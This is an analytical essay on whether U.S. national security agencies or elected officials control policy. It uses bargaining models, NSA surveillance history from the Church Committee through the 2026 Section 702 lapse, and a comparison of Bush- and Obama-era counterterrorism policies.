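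Suppose security policies lie on a line, with higher numbers meaning more aggressive action. The president's ideal is 0, current policy is at −4 and the agency wants 10. He dislikes a policy in proportion to its distance from 0, so he will accept anything from −4 to 4, and the agency offers 4. Although he has all the facts and is free to refuse, policy moves eight steps toward the agency and he is no better off than before.

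Now suppose that he can have his own staff draft a policy at 0, but that the time and political effort this takes are as bad for him as a policy 1 unit further from 0. He will refuse any proposal more than 1 unit from 0, so the agency offers 1. He never has to commission the alternative, because the agency knows that he could. An outsider would see him accept the agency's proposal in both cases and could not tell from the record that he got his way in only one of them.

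The value of a second option depends on who writes it. If the only available drafters share the agency's outlook and would produce a policy at 2, the president's total loss from using them is 3, so the agency can offer a policy at 3. Glennon believes that members of the Trumanite network differ only over details. If so, a president gains little from asking the Pentagon to check the CIA, and would need advisers from outside the network.

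The agency does better when current policy is worse for the president. If policy is at −8, he will accept 8, and if it is at −10 or below, the agency gets the 10 it wants. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with an old bridge. The worse its condition, the more voters will pay for a new one, even if they would all have preferred a cheaper design. Officials therefore have another reason to exaggerate threats. If they persuade the president that current policy is at −8 when it is really at −4, he will accept 8, which is twice as far from his ideal as current policy.

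The same reasoning casts doubt on a popular reform, laws that let a programme lapse unless legislators renew it. Romer and Rosenthal argue that this may strengthen the agency when most legislators would hate to lose the programme, because the agency can present a high request as the only alternative to nothing. A moderate guaranteed budget might control spending better. But their model assumes that everyone already has the relevant information, so it leaves out how a deadline can force officials to explain what they are doing, a benefit that matters a good deal for secret programmes.

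An agency's monopoly over proposals also lasts only as long as its overseers tolerate it. The political scientists Miller and Moe argue that government growth depends mainly on how legislators choose to oversee agencies and organise themselves, and much less on officials who want bigger budgets. A president can similarly insist on several options, but his lack of information makes it hard to know which ones to ask for.

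### What the models leave out

Both models stop when the president makes his choice, and Romer and Rosenthal consider only a single vote. But officials and presidents deal with each other for years, and much can happen after a decision.

Officials can leak news of a refusal. If the bad publicity would leave the president 2 worse off, he will accept a policy at 6 instead of 4. Leaks can also help him, since he may learn from them what an agency has withheld.

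Officials can also carry out a decision slowly or badly. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records to voter registrations and compared the same procurement officers when their own party held the White House and when it did not. When the other party was in power, cost overruns on the contracts they oversaw were larger by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun, and complex contracts were more likely to run late. Survey answers suggest that officers were less motivated under the other party. The effect is small and does not look like sabotage. But the personnel records leave out the identities of staff in sensitive departments such as Defense, so the study is weak evidence about security officials.

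Presidents can fire at least their political appointees. An agency head who expects to lose the job for offering 4 when the president wanted 0 will offer something closer to 0. But the threat works only if the president can find out that a better policy was available, and firing a popular general or CIA director hurts the president politically.

Repeated dealings could help the president too. In the example he is indifferent between accepting 4 and staying at −4, so he loses nothing by refusing and may get a better offer next time, unless he would take the blame for an attack that followed. He also has at most two terms to benefit from a reputation for toughness, while career officials may have decades. A reputation for restraint can be useful as well. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss who deals with many subordinates may do best to overrule them only on important matters. A president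 who stepped in on Iran and Cuba and left the rest alone could be following this strategy, but his behavior would be hard to distinguish from Glennon's exceptions to a norm of deference.

Open clashes are no clearer as evidence. In *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, an agency bargains with a congressional committee without knowing how determined the committee is. The committee sometimes rejects even the agency's best offer because the agency has misjudged the committee's determination. An agency could therefore lose an occasional fight and still get most of what it wants.

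### Telling expertise from lost control

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a long disagreement among political scientists about whether delegating to experts amounts to abdication. The models suggest a test based on what presidents do once they have learned the facts from someone other than the agency. They will mostly keep the agency's policy if a is high and often change it if a is low.

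Presidents tend to investigate when they already suspect something is wrong, so the decisions they investigate will make agencies look less aligned with them than they are. The best cases to study are those in which something outside the president's control, such as a leak or a court order, revealed the facts. Even then we would need private evidence that he kept the policy because he liked it.

Counting how often presidents overrule officials doesn't show who decides, because officials may propose only what they expect the president to accept. Aghion and Tirole point out that any count has to correct for this self-censorship. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, notes that intelligence officials likewise sometimes drop a plan because it might lead to a congressional hearing, which looks to outsiders like no oversight at all. Feinstein, in *Congress in the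 Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies and attributes it to the implied threat of legislation.

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that we would see rare and superficial hearings if Congress had no control over an agency, but also if its control were so good that it seldom needed to use it. To distinguish the two cases, they proposed checking whether an agency's work changes when its overseers' preferences change. They applied this test to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust regulator that many people in the late 1970s considered out of control.

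Weingast and Moran used a liberal lobby group's ratings to measure how liberal the FTC's Senate oversight subcommittee was. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer protection law, when the subcommittee was more liberal. After the 1976 election almost the whole subcommittee changed, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. The new members then attacked the FTC for projects that their predecessors had encouraged, so its supposed runaway behaviour had largely been obedience to the previous subcommittee.

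This is good evidence about one regulator, although a general shift in public opinion could have moved senators and commissioners together. Wood and Waterman complained in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) that studies of this kind suggested political influence without showing its scope or how it worked. Security agencies are harder to test because they publish no list of cases.

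The change from Bush to Obama still offers a version of the same test. Where policy stayed the same, *a* was probably low for at least one of the two presidents, unless they differed only in their speeches or the facts left just one sensible choice.

### Appointments, budgets and complaints

Presidents can try to raise a by appointing people who agree with them. Lewis (2005) found some preliminary evidence that they add more appointees where their views diverge from an agency's, while also considering its competence. The model shows why they have to consider competence. With E = 0.1, a career official with e = 0.9 and a = 0.5 gives the president 0.505, while a loyal newcomer with e = 0.4 and a = 0.95 gives him only 0.442. Lewis (2009) argued that presidents often hand out posts as rewards, and that adding appointees can make agencies harder to control.

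New presidents do bring in allies. Spenkuch and colleagues found that between 1997 and 2019 the party balance among appointees swung sharply whenever the White House changed parties, while the balance among career staff hardly moved.

Zegart found that Congress's threat to cut budgets is unusually weak in intelligence. The intelligence committees examine programmes, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so officials who lose an argument with the intelligence committees can quietly appeal to the appropriators. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV disclosed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted to end a secret satellite programme, but the appropriators had kept it going. The New York Times reported that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. According to Senator Kit Bond, the appropriators usually spent about twenty minutes on the entire intelligence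 bill.

Congress also relies on complaints from outsiders. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight in 1984, in contrast to "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves. Fire alarms save legislators effort because farmers, companies and campaigners watch the agencies that affect them. Few outsiders are in a position to notice problems in intelligence. Zegart counted only 1,101 groups concerned with foreign policy of any kind among the 25,189 in a directory of American associations. Johnson traces the reforms of the 1970s, including the creation of the House and Senate intelligence committees, to newspaper articles in late 1974 alleging that the CIA had spied inside the United States.

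## What does the history of NSA surveillance show about who was in charge?

Control of NSA surveillance shifted from one period to the next. Officials ran the early programmes with little supervision, the White House authorised the warrantless programme of 2001, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after a contractor leaked its existence. The agency kept most of its powers throughout, which supports Glennon's thesis, but several presidents wanted it to have them.

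### The Church Committee and the 1978 act

Few Americans had heard of the NSA before 1975, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church began investigating the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee found that the NSA had received copies of millions of telegrams that entered, left or crossed the United States, under a programme that began in 1945, before the agency existed, and ended in May 1975. The NSA never sought a warrant for them. From the early 1960s to 1973 it also kept a watch list of Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists, and passed their intercepted messages to the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. The committee found no sign of significant foreign support for the protesters. Documents released in 2013 showed that the NSA had tapped Church's overseas calls.

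The telegram programme comes close to pure double government. Truman's defense secretaries reassured the telegraph companies in the 1940s, but Louis Tordella, the NSA's longtime deputy director, testified that the programme then continued with little attention from anyone. The watch list is a less clear example, because other agencies supplied many of the names, and both Johnson and Nixon wanted proof that foreigners were behind the protests.

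Church warned that the NSA's technology could be "turned around on the American people". Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required the government to get a warrant before monitoring Americans' communications for intelligence purposes. The act also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which considers warrant requests in secret and usually hears only the government's side. As far as anyone knows, every president from Carter to Clinton followed the procedure.

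### The White House goes around the law

The NSA wanted wider powers before the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 1999 it was pressing for permission to analyse Americans' phone and email data. Its director, Michael Hayden, proposed broader collection in a report to the incoming Bush administration, and after the attacks he sought approval to monitor people inside the United States.

The administration concluded that parts of the plan were probably illegal. It decided against asking Congress to change the law because it expected Congress to refuse. Bush instead authorised the programme himself, claiming that his power as commander in chief overrode FISA. It began on 4 October 2001. He relied on a secret memorandum by John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the office that tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. The White House did not let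 the NSA read Yoo's memorandum. David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, drafted the orders, and Bush renewed them about every 45 days.

The NSA therefore supplied the idea, but it asked for permission, and the president and his close advisers chose to bypass Congress and the court. This fits a presidency with too much power better than a bureaucracy acting alone. Glennon could reply that Yoo and Addington belonged to the Trumanite network. But if the network includes the president's own lawyers doing what the president wants, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that the executive branch makes the decisions.

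Other appointees were the first to stop part of the programme. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, concluded that some of it was illegal. In March 2004 two White House officials went to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his approval for it, and he refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway. After James Comey, the acting attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign, Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet metadata (records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the messages).

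Glennon is right that a president may back down when senior officials threaten to resign. But these officials wanted less surveillance than the president did, and they were defending a law that Congress had passed 26 years earlier.

The suspension lasted only four months. Justice Department lawyers and NSA officials immediately began working to restore the lost authority, and in July 2004 the FISC's chief judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, signed a secret order that allowed the collection to resume without individual warrants. The NSA's inspector general later wrote that the order "essentially gave NSA the same authority" as before. Apparently none of the court's other judges knew about the programme or the order. The lawyers' revolt gave the collection a firmer legal basis but barely reduced it.

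*The New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. Congress could then have enforced the 1978 act, but in 2008 it passed Section 702, which allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. Obama voted for the law as a senator. He was running for president and had reason to avoid looking weak, but his later decision to keep the programme was at least consistent with a vote he cast before he had to work with the agencies as president.

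### What the FISC's approval rate shows

Glennon thinks the FISC might as well be part of the executive branch. He reports that between 1979 and 2011 it received 32,093 requests, granted 32,087 and turned down eleven. These figures do not add up, since the first two leave only six requests that were not granted. He took them from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that compiled the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress.

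The mismatch arises partly because those reports count applications by the year the government filed them and approvals by the year the court granted them. In 2000 the government filed 1,005 applications and the court approved 1,012, because the court also approved nine that had been pending since December 1999 and left two of the new ones for 2001. Subtracting approvals from applications can therefore undercount refusals. Eleven refusals are consistent with the reports and make the refusal rate about 0.03%.

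Glennon writes that in 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved all but one of 1,789 requests for electronic surveillance, and that the government withdrew the other. These figures show that the court almost never issues a final denial, but not that the judges approve whatever they receive, because the government can withdraw or rewrite a weak application before they rule. According to the Justice Department's report for that year, the court modified 40 proposed orders. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months 24.4% of applications had changed substantially after the court raised questions.

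Since 2015 the administrative office of the federal courts has published figures that reflect objections judges raise before a final ruling. In 2017 the FISC considered 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 unchanged, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 outright, so it changed or refused about 29%. Some of the changes may have been minor.

Walton pointed out that ordinary judges also approve nearly all applications for wiretaps in criminal cases, refusing only five of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012. Either prosecutors are careful about what they submit or ordinary judges defer too, and we can't tell which from the count.

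The approval rate also gives every application the same weight. A warrant for one suspected spy and an order for the phone records of tens of millions of people each count as one approval. It would be more useful to know whether the NSA obeyed the court and whether the court could tell.

Glennon has much better evidence on this question. In a 2011 opinion, the FISC's chief judge, John Bates, wrote that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years. The court had approved the collection of phone records on condition that analysts searched them only when they had good grounds for suspecting a number. Bates wrote that the NSA had broken this rule so often that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The court had formal authority over the programme but relied on the NSA to tell it how the programme was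 being run.

Still, the judges changed programmes when they learned what was happening. For about six months in 2009, Walton barred the NSA from searching the phone records without case-by-case approval. Bates's opinion held that part of the internet collection was unconstitutional, and the NSA changed its procedures. In 2017, after the court objected to further violations, the agency stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice three senators had complained about in 2013. In all these cases the FISC depended on the government to report its own violations, so it could restrain the NSA only to the extent that officials were honest with it.

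### What Obama and Congress knew

Obama continued two large NSA programmes. The agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' phone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks. It also ran PRISM, which obtained data about users of Google, Facebook, Yahoo and other companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Few members of Congress understood how the government was using these laws. James Sensenbrenner, a main author of the Patriot Act, said he had never meant the law to let the government demand every American's phone records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, an Intelligence Committee member who knew about the programme but could not discuss it publicly, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No,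 sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

Clapper later admitted that his answer was false and called it the "least untruthful" one he could give. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, had received briefings on the programmes and did not correct him. Glennon adds that Obama and his senior aides knew or should have known that the answer was false. The overseers who stayed silent chose to let Clapper's deception of the public stand.

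In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the documents that exposed both programmes. Officials first credited the phone records with helping to stop dozens of plots, but a senior NSA official later conceded that they had stopped one. Documents also showed that the NSA had been monitoring the phone of Angela Merkel, Germany's chancellor, since the Bush years. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, reportedly told her German counterpart that Obama had not known about it.

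If Obama did not know, the NSA spied on a close ally's leader for more than four years without telling the president. That would support the double government thesis more strongly than anything in the record from Bush to Obama. But a president who has embarrassed an ally has an obvious reason to say he did not know. In January 2014, Obama promised that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling security reason. He could change the policy once it was public, and nothing suggests that the NSA could have stopped him.

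In July 2013 the House came close to voting to end the phone-records programme. It rejected an amendment by Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, by 217 votes to 205. Clapper and the NSA lobbied hard against the amendment, and the Obama administration worked with Republican leaders to defeat it. In the debate Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, defended the programme by recalling a clue that "we the intelligence community" had missed before 2001. Glennon emphasises that "we", and he is right that Rogers sounded more like a member of the agencies than their overseer. But the president also sided with the agencies, so the vote doesn't show that they defeated him.

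### The end of the phone-records programme

Glennon wrote before anyone knew what the leaks would lead to. He dismissed the panel that Obama appointed to review surveillance because it operated under the office of the Director of National Intelligence. But in December 2013 the panel recommended that the government stop storing phone records in bulk. The next month the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, concluded that the phone records programme lacked a sound legal basis.

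The courts were slower. Within two weeks in December 2013, one federal judge found the programme probably unconstitutional and another upheld it. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorise it. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the New York plaintiffs could show that the surveillance affected them, because they were Verizon customers and Snowden had leaked the order directed at Verizon.

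Congress let Section 215 lapse on 1 June 2015 and passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the FISC's approval to obtain those connected to a particular target. The act also directed the court to hear from an outside lawyer in most cases that raised important new legal questions, and required the government to publish significant rulings. The NSA stopped the old bulk collection that November.

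The system that replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records worked badly. In 2017 the NSA gathered 534 million call records while pursuing 40 targets. The next year it deleted all the records it had received since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and it soon stopped using the system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the system had cost $100 million and produced only two leads that the FBI did not already have. In 2019 the Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal power behind the system permanent, but Congress let it expire in March 2020.

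The NSA had also ended its bulk collection of internet metadata in 2011, after Wyden and Senator Mark Udall pressed for proof that it was useful. So although Glennon expects officials to prefer existing programmes, they will sometimes close one, at least when it causes trouble and produces few results.

In 2020, almost five years after the old phone-records programme ended, a federal appeals court in California ruled that it had been illegal. The case concerned Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to Somali militants. Officials had presented his case as the programme's one success. The judges upheld his conviction but said the classified evidence did not support the officials' account of how much the phone records had contributed.

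Congress did not face united opposition from the executive branch when it ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, because Obama had asked for the change and his intelligence director, James Clapper, had accepted it. Michael Hayden, a retired NSA director, joked that he would have answered "And this is it after two years? Cool!" if someone had told him in advance that Snowden's leaks would restrict the NSA no more than this.

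### Is reform circular?

Glennon argues that reforms of this kind can't return control to the elected branches and the courts, because only those institutions can pass and enforce the reforms, and they no longer have the power to do so. He thinks judges or other checks inside the agencies would also fail, because a network that resists outside restraint has no reason to accept internal restraint.

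Glennon's examples of failed checks don't all show presidents losing power. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who led a 1975 inquiry into the CIA for President Ford, privately asked its director, "do you really have to present all this material to us?" In 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the lawyers who had approved warrantless surveillance, but had to stop because its investigators could not get security clearances. The attorney general testified that Bush personally blocked the clearances, so this check failed because the president used his power.

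The argument is circular only if the Madisonian institutions have no power at all. If their power rises and falls, a law they pass when they are strong can still bind officials when they are weak. The 1978 act worked like this for 23 years, and it gave the Justice Department's lawyers grounds to refuse in 2004. But Glennon could fairly say that the reform lasted only until somebody badly wanted to break it, since a president secretly set the act aside in the first great emergency and Congress legalised much of what he had done in 2008.

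The 2015 reform has lasted, but the programme it ended had little value, so it shows only that Congress can end a programme the agencies can do without. Both reforms also followed leaks to the press. Neither Congress nor the courts had stopped the surveillance while it was secret, so the elected institutions may need somebody inside the agencies to break the rules before they can use the power they have. Depending on leaks is an unreliable way to run a democracy, and it is risky for leakers such as Snowden, whom the government charged under the Espionage Act.

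### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 is a harder test because the agencies value it far more. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure measures how often officials use the information, some of which might be available by other means.

Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISC their rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans' information. If the court approves the rules, the agencies can choose targets for a year without a separate order for each. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). One approval therefore covers more people than all the individual applications in Glennon's table.

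The targets must be foreigners abroad, but the agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with them, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Privacy groups want Congress to require one. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Constitution does not require a warrant for searches reasonably designed to gather foreign intelligence. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled otherwise in a decision published in January 2025, though she still let prosecutors use the evidence. In April 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

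Congress instead made 56 smaller changes in 2024 and wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the number had already halved in 2023, before the new law, so the FBI may have been cutting back to avoid a stricter one. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics still disagree about what the figures mean.

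The next deadline came during Donald Trump's second administration. Trump had urged Republicans in 2024 to "KILL FISA", and Tulsi Gabbard, his Director of National Intelligence, had introduced a bill in 2020 to repeal parts of it. By April 2026 she was among the officials pressing Congress to extend Section 702, and Republican leaders were counting on Trump to win over doubters in their party, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Glennon would expect an outsider to change her mind once she had the job. But her briefings may have persuaded her, or the power may have seemed less dangerous to her once her own side held it.

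Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension of Section 702 in the Senate on 5 June (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026), and a short-term extension failed in the House six days later. Trump had lost Democratic votes by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist from mortgage regulation, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time since 2008. Congress had rejected something both the White House and the agencies wanted, which should almost never happen in Glennon's account.

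The surveillance continued. The FISC had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that favours a warrant requirement, says that approval ends on 17 March 2027. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback was nine more months of the same surveillance, so members of Congress could vote no without causing an immediate loss of intelligence.

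On 6 June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, planning for a longer lapse, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance without the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Without such an order or a new statute, the government would generally have to persuade the FISC that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent.

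The Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, but the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before their party took control. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, said that if Congress waited until 2027 it would pass "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

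In mid-November negotiators had still not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. If Congress renews it in that bill without a warrant requirement, the lapse will have done the agencies very little harm. If Congress imposes a warrant requirement over their objections, that would be the most serious defeat it has dealt them since 1978. The president would be repeating what Bush did in 2001 if he replaced the law with an executive order in March 2027.

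## Is policy continuity simply the result of expertise and shared circumstances?

Expertise and shared circumstances explain much of the continuity between Bush and Obama, but not all of it. Congress and the courts had already changed some of the policies that Obama kept, and Congress stopped him from closing Guantánamo. Other policies expanded under him in the direction the security agencies favoured. Glennon's critics have proposed several ordinary explanations for this record. Most of these would also produce the similarity between presidents that Glennon expects, so choosing between the explanations requires examining which policies changed, when, and who pushed for the changes.

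### What stayed, what ended and what grew

Glennon grants that Obama ended torture, but he quotes John Rizzo, the CIA's top lawyer under both Bush and Obama, who said that the new administration otherwise "changed virtually nothing" in the agency's programmes. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, came to a similar view in *The Cheney Fallacy* (May 2009). He reviewed eleven parts of Bush's counterterrorism policy and found that Obama had copied most of them, expanded some and narrowed only a little. The table combines the two accounts.

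| Policy | Bush's last years | Obama | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guantánamo | Open, though Bush said he wanted to close it | Tried to close it and failed | Stayed |
| Detention without trial | Claimed the power to hold al-Qaeda and Taliban members | Made nearly the same claim | Stayed |
| State secrets privilege | Made broad claims in court | Made the same claims in at least three lawsuits by May 2009 | Stayed |
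| Military commissions | Tried suspects under rules Congress had approved | Paused them, then revived them with somewhat stronger rights for defendants | Stayed |
| Rendition (sending suspects to other countries) | Relied on foreign promises not to torture | Kept the same legal test | Stayed |
| CIA interrogation programme | Allowed harsh methods, though fewer than in 2002 | Limited the CIA to the military's field manual | Ended |
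| Drone strikes in Pakistan | About 47 in eight years | 283 by September 2012 | Grew |

Guantánamo is the best-known example of policy continuity but among the weakest evidence for Glennon's thesis, because Congress, an elected branch, kept the prison open against the president's wishes. Closing it might not have helped the prisoners much, however, because Obama chose to keep claiming the power to detain them. His lawyers argued that he could hold members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban indefinitely, wherever American forces caught them. Judge Reggie Walton found the differences from Bush's position "of a minimal if not ephemeral character".

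Obama did end the interrogation programme in his first week in office. But Goldsmith thinks the break was smaller than it looked, because a Supreme Court ruling, a new law and public disgust had led Bush's officials to narrow the CIA's methods by 2007. Glennon adds that Obama's administration prosecuted nobody for the earlier abuse, although Obama had concluded that waterboarding was torture.

Under Obama, the drone campaign grew sixfold in less than half the time Bush had been in office, and by September 2012 Obama's strikes had killed an estimated 1,494 to 2,618 people. The change was one of degree, since the CIA was still running the same programme on the same theory that the country was at war with al-Qaeda. But if Obama had cut the strikes to a sixth of their old number, nobody would have called that continuity. His administration also used the Espionage Act against leakers eight times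 in his first term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years. Glennon claims that policy hardly changes, but these figures fit better with the claim that security powers grow easily and rarely shrink.

Some entries on Glennon's list are policies the administration sought but did not get. He says it restricted prisoners' access to lawyers, but the newspaper report he cites is about a judge rejecting the new rules. The Supreme Court also ruled unanimously against the administration over putting GPS trackers on suspects' cars. Libya is on the list because Obama joined the war there without Congress's approval, but Gates opposed that war, so it is a poor example of officials getting their way.

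Glennon collected examples of policies that continued but did not count those that changed or ended. A fairer audit would cover every security programme that existed in January 2009 and count how many Obama wanted to change and how many of those he managed to change. Nobody outside the government could complete it, since many of the programmes are secret.

How much continuity one finds also depends on the starting date. In The New Republic's *Breaking Away*, the law professor David Cole objected to the near-unanimous view that Obama had carried on Bush's policies. *David Cole on Continuity and Change*, published on the national security law website Lawfare, replied that the answer depends greatly on one's perspective. In 2002 Bush was claiming the power to override acts of Congress, and Obama looks very different from the Bush of that year. Another Lawfare writer could think of no counterterrorism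 action that still rested on such a claim by the end of Bush's presidency, and therefore saw more continuity from 2009 onwards.

### Policies that Congress and the courts had already changed

Goldsmith developed this observation into the fullest alternative to Glennon's thesis. In *Obama*, a summary of his 2012 book *Power and Constraint*, he argues that Obama kept Bush's policies mainly because other institutions had "vetted, altered, and blessed" them. Journalists exposed secret programmes, and judges struck down or questioned several of them. Congress rewrote the rules on surveillance, detention and military trials and then approved the results. Lawyers and inspectors inside the agencies enforced limits that dated from the 1970s. By 2009 the policies had broad legal and political support, which a president would have given up by dropping them.

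In spring 2008, according to Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, Goldsmith predicted that the next president, even Obama, would not undo Bush's policies, because the Bush administration had already revised many of them to satisfy its critics. The prediction largely came true, but Glennon's theory would have led to the same one, so Goldsmith's success does not favour one explanation over the other.

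Glennon calls the consensus "synthetic". In his view, each of the three branches moved its public position toward what the Trumanite network already wanted, rather than reaching agreement through debate. He doubts that the public agreed at all, citing a July 2013 poll in which 47% of Americans worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% worried more that they had not gone far enough. He also points out that agreement does not show that a policy is good, since Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed on going to war in Vietnam.

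Historians can check whether security officials or elected politicians pushed for a policy first. The NSA wanted wider surveillance before 2001, and Congress legalised much of it in 2008, as Glennon would expect. On interrogation, the pressure came from Congress. Goldsmith describes Republican senators who defied Bush and worked with generals to limit his discretion over prisoners. The generals belong to Glennon's network, so he would have to say that the network was divided over more than the minor differences he allows.

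The two men also disagree about the inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside each agency. Glennon says they "snored through everything", including the waterboarding of suspected terrorists. Goldsmith says that an investigator inside the CIA discovered abuses in the interrogation programme and helped to change it long before the public knew. If Goldsmith is right, an internal check worked on one of the worst programmes of the period, but too late to prevent the abuse. A newspaper, not the inspector, told the public about the CIA's secret prisons.

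Goldsmith's explanation is weakest for policies that Congress and the courts never debated in public. According to a book that Glennon cites, Obama continued every covert action programme he inherited from Bush, as well as a secret cyberattack campaign against Iran. Goldsmith himself wrote in 2009 that rendition and targeted killing had gone on for more than a decade without resistance from Congress. If policies lasted because other institutions had reviewed them, the unreviewed programmes should have been the most likely to change, but they seem to have lasted just as well.

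The approval may also have reflected party loyalty more than scrutiny. During the 2012 campaign, Goldsmith expected the same policies to meet less resistance under a re-elected Obama than under his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney. A reviewer for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, called Goldsmith's explanation for the continuity "debatable" and rejected his optimism about how the consensus had formed.

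### The same threat reports

A simpler explanation is that Obama learned things in office that changed his mind. Goldsmith points out that Obama now read the same threat reports as Bush and faced the same enemy with the same poor information. He quotes John F. Kennedy, who found after nearly two years as president that making speeches was much easier than making the final judgments. Some policies thought to have begun under Bush were also older. Every wartime president had claimed the right to hold enemy fighters without trial, and rendition began under Clinton or earlier.

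Glennon concedes that double government gives the country technical expertise, institutional memory, speed and stable policy, and shields decisions from swings in public opinion. But the officials who describe the threat to the president also run the programmes that are supposed to meet it. Gene Healy, who reviewed Glennon's book for the Cato Institute, recounts a story from James Mann's *The Obamians* about the 2008 handover. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, and other senior intelligence officials set out to frighten the incoming team into keeping the existing programmes. They privately called this the "Aw, Shit! Campaign", and Healy thinks it worked.

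Frightening briefings can also be accurate. To find out whether these were, historians would need to compare them, once declassified, with what the agencies knew and what al-Qaeda could do. The phone-records programme counts against the expertise explanation, since officials greatly overstated how many plots it had stopped.

Several other governments had their own intelligence services and faced the same terrorists. Goldsmith noted that most American allies rejected the idea of a war on al-Qaeda and thought that arrests and trials were enough. If the threat alone determined policy, the allies should have moved closer to the American position. The comparison is only partial, however, because they had not suffered an attack on the scale of 11 September and could leave much of the fighting to the United States.

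If secret information changed Obama's mind, his views should have shifted after he began to receive the president's briefings. This may have happened with military commissions, which he suspended on taking office and revived in May 2009. But he voted to legalise much of Bush's surveillance in 2008, while he was still a candidate.

Goldsmith gives another reason that has little to do with expertise, which is that Obama inherited problems he would not have created. Closing Guantánamo would have been easy if Bush had never sent anyone there, and prosecutors could have tried more suspects in ordinary courts if interrogators had not extracted evidence by force. Obama's handling of new cases is the best evidence on this point. He sent no new prisoners to Guantánamo, which suggests he disliked the policy and could not escape its consequences. But he increased drone strikes, which he could have slowed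 at any time.

### Presidents who choose their officials

Decades before Glennon, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that officials have only as much power as presidents let them have. His paper *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) criticised *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which explained policy partly by the routines and rivalries of government agencies. Krasner argued that the president appoints the heads of those agencies, influences their budgets, can give their work to others and decides whose advice to hear. In his view, officials make policy on their own only when the president is not paying attention, and presidents pay attention to whatever they care about. Krasner also thought that routines could not explain sharp changes, such as Richard Nixon's decision to visit China.

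During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy took advice from his brother Robert, whose job as attorney general did not entitle him to a role in the decision. The president also overruled his advisers when they decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba.

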